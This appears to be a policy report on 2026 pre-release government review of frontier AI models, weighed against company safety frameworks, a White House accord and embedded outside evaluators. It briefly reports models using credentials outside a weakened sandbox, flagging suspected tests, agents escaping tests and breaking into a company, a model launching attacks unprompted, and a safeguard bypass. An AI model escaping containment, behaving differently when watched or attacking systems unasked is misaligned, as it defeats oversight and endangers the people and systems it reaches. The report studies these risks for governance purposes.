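Anthropic's models came first, on November 9, when it released Fable 5.2 to all users and offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks for cybersecurity or biomedical work (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design as testers of the underlying model before release, but no American agency.

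American officials may still have reviewed Mythos 5.2 in secret. In June, Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help them test it. The company calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so the promise appears to cover it. If officials did test the model, the launch coverage does not report what they concluded.

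Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. One reason was that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. But the new models were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement is probably real, but it is less reassuring than the lower rate alone would suggest.

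Anthropic's safety framework imposes extra duties if AI doubles the pace of the company's research. The company was free to judge this for itself, and shortly before its shares went on sale it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the threshold. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up progress inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.3. That is close to the threshold, but the estimate was for a newer internal model, so it does not prove him right about Mythos 5.2. He also reported that a day after the launch Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

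OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for hard professional and scientific projects. Bloomberg reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. UK AISI published its Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after launch. The result doesn't show whether the institute had the model early enough to influence the release.

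There is less evidence about Google. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, thanked users for their patience and said the team had been working to make Gemini 4 Carbon's frontier-level cyber capabilities safe for defenders and for wider use. Google offered the model only to developers and to subscribers on its top plan. Google appears to have chosen both to delay the model and to limit its release. Mowshowitz reports that two more models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon, followed later in the month. CAISI could have examined any of the three under its agreement with Google, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

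### Choosing the trusted partners

The order has developers and officials choose the trusted partners together but gives no criteria. Another part of the text may indicate who could qualify. It directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

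Developers had partner programmes before the order existed. Anthropic runs one, Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. It grew in early June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). The export controls then gave the government a veto over who was on the list. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, some American organisations got it back first, and Anthropic had to keep negotiating for the rest, including its foreign partners. With GPT-5.6, officials approved each customer from the start. By November Anthropic was also taking applications for Mythos through its verification programmes.

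Early access is meant to give defenders a head start on repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used several generations of Claude to find and fix flaws in its software. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Anthropic had an interest in publicising his comment, but Grinstead is one of the people who have to fix the bugs.

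Giving Mozilla early access protects Firefox's many users as well as Mozilla's own staff, because those users benefit from every repair. A community bank, by contrast, runs mostly software that other companies wrote, and it may have nobody who can act on a list of vulnerabilities. Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, said that some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Smaller organisations would probably benefit more if their software suppliers got early access than if they got it themselves.

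The obvious objection is that choosing who gets early access favours some companies over their competitors. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework could create a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models early, significantly affecting competition. A bank in the programme can secure its systems before a rival can. It may also learn to use the model for other work, unless the terms limit use to defence.

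Chris Boehm, field technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, doubted that a small programme does much good. When only 200 organisations have a capability, he said, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". He is right that 200 is a small number, but he understates how much the choice of organisations matters, since 200 companies whose software is widely used could protect a large part of the economy.

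Partners can have conflicts of interest. Amazon belongs to Glasswing, sells Claude through its cloud service and makes competing models. Its report also led to the export controls. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and discouraging partners from reporting flaws would be worse. Still, a partner's report can take a rival's product off the market, which is a good reason for someone independent to check it before the government acts.

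The alternative to choosing partners is to give everyone the model at once, including attackers. That would be fairer to competitors but worse for security when a model is as capable as Mythos. The government could keep most of the security benefit and reduce the favouritism by publishing the criteria for choosing partners, letting organisations apply, and setting a deadline for ending the exclusive period.

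### Whether a developer can really refuse

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question. It remained open after the framework was completed, because the doubts come mostly from powers outside the framework.

Export controls are the most serious of these. In June, the Commerce Department used them to take a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market within hours, without a detailed explanation. The controls formally applied only to foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers. But it would have lost its foreign customers, and its foreign employees could not have worked with the model, which would seriously harm any leading AI company.

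The government is also a customer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. A judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, Geo News reported, but the legal fight was still going on in September. The damage was limited, since Anthropic was making Fable 5.1 available to other agencies at the time. The dispute shows that officials will use purchasing against a developer, but it doesn't show that they would do so over testing, because Anthropic had not been accused of refusing a review.

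In the long run, milder pressure to take part could come from the courts. Ropes & Gray pointed out that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect from a responsible company. If a developer skipped the review and its model then helped someone attack a hospital, the developer might have trouble explaining that choice to a jury.

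Defenders of the framework reply that the order does not require developers to submit a model or penalize them for declining, and that the government is not publicly known to have punished a refusal. The export controls were not such a punishment, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch. When Meta stayed outside CAISI's testing, officials asked it to sign an agreement. That is consistent with a voluntary scheme, although Meta's models may not have been strong enough for officials to push harder.

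This reply is correct about the law, but it does not settle the two June cases. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, which is how an official would describe a licence. Anthropic reportedly promised to collaborate on future releases in talks held while its best products were offline or restricted. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after seeing this happen to its main competitor. Both companies say they want to work with the government, and probably mean it, but agreements made in those circumstances are weak evidence that they felt free to refuse.

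The framework is therefore voluntary in law, and probably voluntary in practice for a company whose models are well behind the leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could legally refuse a review, but would take a considerable risk because they could not know how Commerce would respond. The best test of whether the framework is voluntary in practice for these companies would be for one of them to decline a review openly and launch anyway, which none is known to have done.

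## How government review compares with company commitments and private evaluators

Almost three years before the June order, the leading developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to let outsiders help. They have since added written safety policies, a White House accord and evaluators who work inside their offices. How much a government review adds depends on how much these arrangements already do and whether the companies stick to them.

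### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the commitments that Biden announced in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Three of the eight commitments bear directly on pre-release review. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models before release, looking for risks such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model.

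The commitments' main weakness was that they did not specify what a company should do if its testers found something dangerous. A company could discover that a model gave real help with a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still have met its commitments as long as it reported the finding.

Sixteen companies addressed this gap at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included xAI, which had not signed the earlier commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds.

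On paper, company commitments are much stricter than the June order, which never requires anyone to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them.

### What the safety frameworks require

Companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of the version it describes.

| Framework | Trigger | Tests | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
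| Anthropic, February 2026 | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that doubles the pace of the company's research | Capability tests and staff surveys, summarised in regular risk reports | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Stronger safeguards and a published case that the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
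| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, plus signs of misalignment | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level | Internal governance councils | Tighter security, and a written safety case before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a specified catastrophe through hacking or chemical or biological weapons | Threat modelling, expert attacks and studies of how much the model helps people | Senior leaders | High risk: no release. Critical risk: development stops |
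| xAI, August 2025 | Answering more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, or lying more than half the time on a test of honesty | Standard benchmarks and banks of restricted questions | Staff whom the company designates as risk owners | More safeguards before release; possible shutdown in an emergency |

Most of these policies depend on how dangerous the model itself is, while xAI's numerical limits depend on how the finished product behaves. Those limits are easy to check, but a model could refuse 96% of restricted questions and still be very dangerous in the hands of anyone who got around the refusals. The limit on lying is also very loose, since it allows the model to lie half the time.

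Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", a Meta model may not reach it if a rival's model already gives the same help. This rule is sensible for one company deciding about one model, but if the whole industry applied it, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone else.

### Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

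The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little, because its rivals would catch up within weeks and the most capable model would then belong to a company that had promised less. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

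But a company is most tempted to cut corners when competition is close. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so if a "significant" lead means one longer than that, the condition for a pause will rarely be met. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for what competitors were doing.

In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks its models pose and a roadmap for improving its safeguards. That was a gain, because outsiders can check a published argument more easily than a private decision not to pause. But publishing a report doesn't prevent a company from taking a bad risk, even if the report reveals it.

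### Have companies kept their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

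These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but never described how would have scored zero. The researchers reasonably concluded that companies making public promises should publish evidence of keeping them. Since then, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks, which makes part of a voluntary promise a legal duty, and OpenAI has described encrypting Astra's saved versions. Both changes would probably raise scores without proving that the weights are safe.

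The Seoul frameworks did worse in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear threshold for pausing development, and Anthropic's rewrite of its framework two months later moved further away from setting one.

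This study graded documents, so a company's score may not match its behavior. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades and after many accidents. Still, all 12 companies wrote these documents voluntarily, and none scored above about a third of the available marks.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that has campaigned for slower AI development, collected companies' own accounts of their testing. OpenAI said it had given early and final versions of its o3 model to the American and British government institutes and to private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. An expert panel then graded seven companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed.

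The index covers much more than compliance, and letter grades from a small panel involve a lot of judgement. But its ranking of the American companies roughly matches how much outside testing each had accepted at the time. xAI published its full framework a month later, after missing its own deadline, and agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models. The index's December 2025 edition still gave no company more than a C+.

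None of these studies covers the summer of 2026, when agents escaped from tests at several companies, or the promises that followed. The scores are best used as evidence that companies keep specific, public promises more reliably than vague ones.

### The White House Accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 asks for four layers of control. Its signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to:

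- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and fix any problems
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement and receive the auditor's reports

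The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for an auditor to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve a company whose controls were weak but worked as designed. The quoted sentence does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release.

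Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked in Fortune who would audit the auditors, under a headline that described a "giant loophole" in the deal (Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells the kind of accredited service that stricter rules would require, but her question is fair. The standards due on January 31, 2027 may answer it, though the signatories are writing them.

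The accord has no legal force of its own, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, a signatory that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment, although a company that publicly claimed to follow it and didn't might face a complaint under consumer-protection law. Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny of the June order and towards what Trump called "self-policing". The accord and the order can operate together, since an auditor checking a company's monitoring would not interfere with officials scoring its model. The greater risk is that officials treat the audits as a substitute for government review.

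### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before release and sent back a report. Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a longer period, so they can watch a model during training, read internal records and interview staff. In his September 12 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators and promised they could publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access".

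Within a week, Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture was an awkward choice. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that does a lot of other business with a company may be slow to publish bad news about it.

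The right to publish was harder to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but to explain a risk, evaluators often need the same details that rivals would most like to know, such as how a model was trained.

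Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR, the non-profit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started here with a review of the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report.
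- The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. Anthropic can redact confidential details, and the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions.
- At the top, evaluators have much the same publication rights and access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

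Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. It still gets far more access than the June order guarantees the government, and the order's 30-day limit doesn't apply to METR.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's programme followed on November 16. In October, the company had fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who saw colleagues dismissed may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

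OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. A six-person team from Apollo Research is spending four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

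Transluce has published the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, it gets access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many records of past tests. It takes no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Its staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

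Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had chosen its partners well, but observed that none of the four would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which is close to what the accord asks an auditor to do.

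Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. The programme may well meet them, because the accord promised much less than Altman had.

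Short visits have drawbacks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face breach spent only six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents. The team warned that those agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the warning comes from the investigators' own report.

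### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of what a well-placed private evaluator can add. Anthropic claimed in its February risk report that the danger from automating its own research was low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought was not very informative because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

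For the August report, METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the report, which said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

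Anthropic's extra duties begin at 2, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its review. The review may not have caused that decision, but without it the public would have had only the company's more reassuring wording.

Readers still couldn't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended it because the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason for some secrecy, but it is also convenient for a company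 about to sell shares, and only people who have seen the redacted passages can tell how much of the redaction it justifies.

This assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work. METR also has an interest in keeping companies' trust, because an evaluator that lost a company's trust would no longer be able to study its models. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but *Featured Research* discloses that it relies on companies for access and for free use of their models.

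### The three kinds of testing compared

| | Government review | Company testing | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Hacking under the June order; biology, chemistry and autonomy under separate agreements | Those in the company's own framework | Those the company agrees to, often misalignment and the quality of its safeguards |
| Access | Up to 30 days under the order; depth negotiated in private | Complete, from the start of training | Anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside the company |
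| Independence | No commercial stake, but exposed to political pressure | None | METR and Transluce take no fee, but companies choose evaluators and control their access |
| Publication | American framework and benchmark secret; UK AISI publishes some results | System cards and risk reports that the company writes itself | Their own reports, with redactions; some need the company's approval |
| Consequence of a bad result | No power to block a release under the order; export controls remain possible | Delay, limits or new safeguards, if the company chooses | Publicity, and a report to the company's leaders or board |

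Private evaluators have already studied models that companies use only internally, which the June order does not cover. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

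The table also shows how much all three depend on the developer's consent. A company that disliked its private evaluator could end the contract or narrow the scope of the next one. It could also decline a government review, though at greater risk.

### Does government review only repeat what companies do?

Critics of government review can point out that a developer knows its own model best. Its staff have studied it for months, can run more tests than any agency, and know which tools bring out its abilities. Most of the frameworks already cover hacking, the only danger the order's benchmark measures. OpenAI itself concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and limited the release accordingly. On this view, officials delay customers' access by spending a month repeating work that the company has done better.

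Some of this is right, but repeating a test is useful when the second tester has different incentives or looks for problems in different places. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and UK AISI found that Astra tended to launch attacks without being asked, which had not shown up in OpenAI's simulation of everyday work.

Those successes came from other government testers under other agreements, so they don't prove that the NSA's review adds anything, and the results of reviews under the order are secret. Testers outside government can also find what a developer missed. Amazon's researchers found the way past Fable's safeguards that Anthropic, two governments and several private groups had all missed. The case for a second opinion is strong, but much of it would apply equally to a good private evaluator.

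The government could avoid much of the duplication by rerunning only a small sample of the developer's tests to check the results. It could then spend most of its 30 days on tests that the developer can't run or has no reason to run.

### Does only the government have the secrets?

The other main argument for government review is that companies can't run some tests themselves. American law restricts information about nuclear weapons design, so a developer without cleared staff can't properly check whether its model's answers about a bomb are correct. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American warheads. In 2025 the two reported that they had built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones.

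The NSA has a similar advantage in hacking. It knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and it may know of unpublished software flaws. A benchmark based on that knowledge could measure whether a model would help a real adversary attack a real target, which public puzzles can only approximate.

The government doesn't have to do all the classified testing itself. Contractors' employees also hold security clearances, as do staff at the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed bringing in. Officials could clear a few private evaluators and give them the threat information they need. That would take months and reveal the secrets to more people, but it would provide a check on the NSA's judgement.

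Classified information is also less useful for assessing some risks than others. Much of the relevant biology is in published papers. Irregular's results show that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in real software, apparently without relying on classified information. For misalignment, the best evidence is usually in training records and in what employees have noticed. METR's team at Anthropic is probably better placed to find that evidence than an agency that has access to a model for 30 days.

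So the argument for leaving review to the government is strongest for nuclear weapons and attacks by foreign states, and much weaker for other risks. Sharing findings would help with those other risks. For example, Transluce's unredacted report will go to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. If OpenAI also sent a copy to cleared officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, those officials could look for the same problems in other companies' models without OpenAI or the government having to publish its secrets.

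## Judging whether a review was sound

A hospital choosing an AI model can't repeat the government's tests, and neither can most members of Congress, so they have to judge a review mainly by how the reviewers worked. That helps them decide how far to trust the result, although a careful process doesn't prove that a model is safe, and even a careless review may catch a dangerous flaw.

### Five tests for an outsider

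Someone without a security clearance can ask five questions about a review:

1. Were the criteria public before the review began? A developer should be able to find out which models qualify, what reviewers look for and who decides. If the rules are secret, officials can treat two similar models differently without anyone noticing.
2. Could the evaluators report bad news? They should be independent of the developer, and no political official should be able to soften or bury a finding.
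3. Did they have enough staff and time? A clean result from three people in a week means much less than one from a full team in a month.
4. Did anyone publish the results, at least in summary? Readers need to know whether the reviewers found little risk or hardly looked for it.
5. Is there a record of what changed? It should link each serious finding to a fix, a restriction or an explanation of why the developer did nothing.

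American car safety does well on several of these criteria. The Associated Press says the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. Unlike crash data, the details of a hacking test could help someone cause the harm being tested for, so an AI reviewer can reasonably keep more secret than a car-safety agency does. But the White House has kept nearly everything secret.

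### The fight over the unpublished framework

The secrecy around the August framework extends to individual reviews. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say whether they took part. A developer can therefore stay silent whether it refused a review or did badly in one. The public knows little about the review of GPT-6 Astra beyond Altman's description of the process as "productive".

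The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the relevant law. On September 9 the center, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 26 other organisations sent Trump a letter. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

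The letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asks for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", but accepts that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions. It argues that Congress needs the document because members are writing their own rules for frontier AI, and it predicts that secrecy will reduce public trust in the government. That trust was already low in CBS News polling, where nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

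The coalition's press release overstated one point. It called the framework the only federal check on models before deployment, as Rocco wrote in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*. The Commerce Department's centre can also test models before release under its own agreements with developers. But the full terms of those agreements aren't public either, so the complaint about secrecy is still valid.

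On August 7, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, legal basis and terms of participation. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the value of the records is "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through review. The Act lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets, but requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

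### Who knows the rules

Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations about the framework. The coalition warned in its letter that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. Stan (2026) raised the same problem in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

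The complaint is strongest for small companies with closed models. A start-up that hasn't seen the framework would have to agree to a review without reading its terms, while a large developer that has seen it can prepare for the review, plan its launch around it and argue with officials about the wording. Before the August 4 meeting, Semafor wrote that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

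Open-weight developers have a weaker case because the framework reportedly exempts their models, but secrecy can still hurt them. They know about the exemption only from press reports, so they can't tell whether it would last if an open model matched the best closed ones. Some customers may also prefer a model that has been through government review, even though nobody outside can tell them what the review involved.

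### The case for secrecy

The best argument against publishing the NSA's benchmark is that a test of hacking ability reveals what the testers know about hacking. If the benchmark draws on unpublished flaws or on the methods of foreign intelligence services, publishing it would disclose them.

A columnist at Semafor says the review's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming, which could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence. The columnist says the review was never meant to certify models as safe, and doubts that anyone can certify such a general technology. The columnist also says that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that people shouldn't fear officials are hiding something important, because there is nothing to hide yet.

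The argument about hacking knowledge justifies a secret benchmark, which the order already classifies, but not hiding the steps of the review, its deadlines or the names of the officials who decide. The government has published rules for secret decisions before, in an area just as sensitive. In 2017 the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it for their own use. The charter names the agencies and lists what they must weigh, while decisions about individual flaws stay secret. The NSA runs the secretariat for that process, so it has experience working under published rules.

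If the review is only an early warning, officials have less reason to publish its findings. But they should then avoid phrases like Lutnick's "analyze and approve", which suggest they have cleared a model. If the framework really contains little of substance, publishing it would do little harm.

A better argument for keeping some results secret is that developers take part voluntarily, and may be less willing to hand over a model if a bad score could soon appear in the press. This argument applies only to findings about individual models, not to the rules. Companies also publish unflattering results themselves, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, so a short official summary probably wouldn't deter many of them.

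### The questions senators asked in August

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on August 3, the day a White House official said the framework was complete. Their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked nine questions about government limits on AI models and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework was still secret more than a month after the letter.

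Several of the senators' questions closely match the tests above. They asked what the standards are for restricting a model and which officials apply them. They asked whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking, and what a company can do if it disagrees, including whether it gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence and an appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer can fix, and both of these from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk. After the argument over Fable, that question is probably the most useful of the nine.

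The senators argued mainly that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model will plan around the uncertainty, perhaps by using Chinese models. As evidence, they wrote in their letter that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the Fable suspension. They also wrote that the company OpenAI's agents broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

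Neither example shows much about secrecy. Share prices move for many reasons, and the American models may have refused because of safeguards their developers would have added anyway. But the general point about predictability is sound, and it gives the companies themselves a reason to want published rules.

### Independence and resources at CAISSI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre, matters to outsiders mainly because it used to publish some of its evaluations, which let people without a clearance check the government's work. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why those reports had stopped.

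The centre's leadership has been unstable too. Its last permanent director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over in April. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run the centre's parent body. He has relevant technical experience, but holding both jobs leaves him less time for the centre, and an acting director may find it harder to resist pressure from superiors.

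The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre informally reported to a White House office. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

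There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but because no reports are published, outsiders would have little chance of noticing. An informal reporting line is also harder to check than a formal one. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, report to both the head of their agency and Congress. CAISI could do the same, which would let it work with the White House without giving the White House sole control over unfavorable findings.

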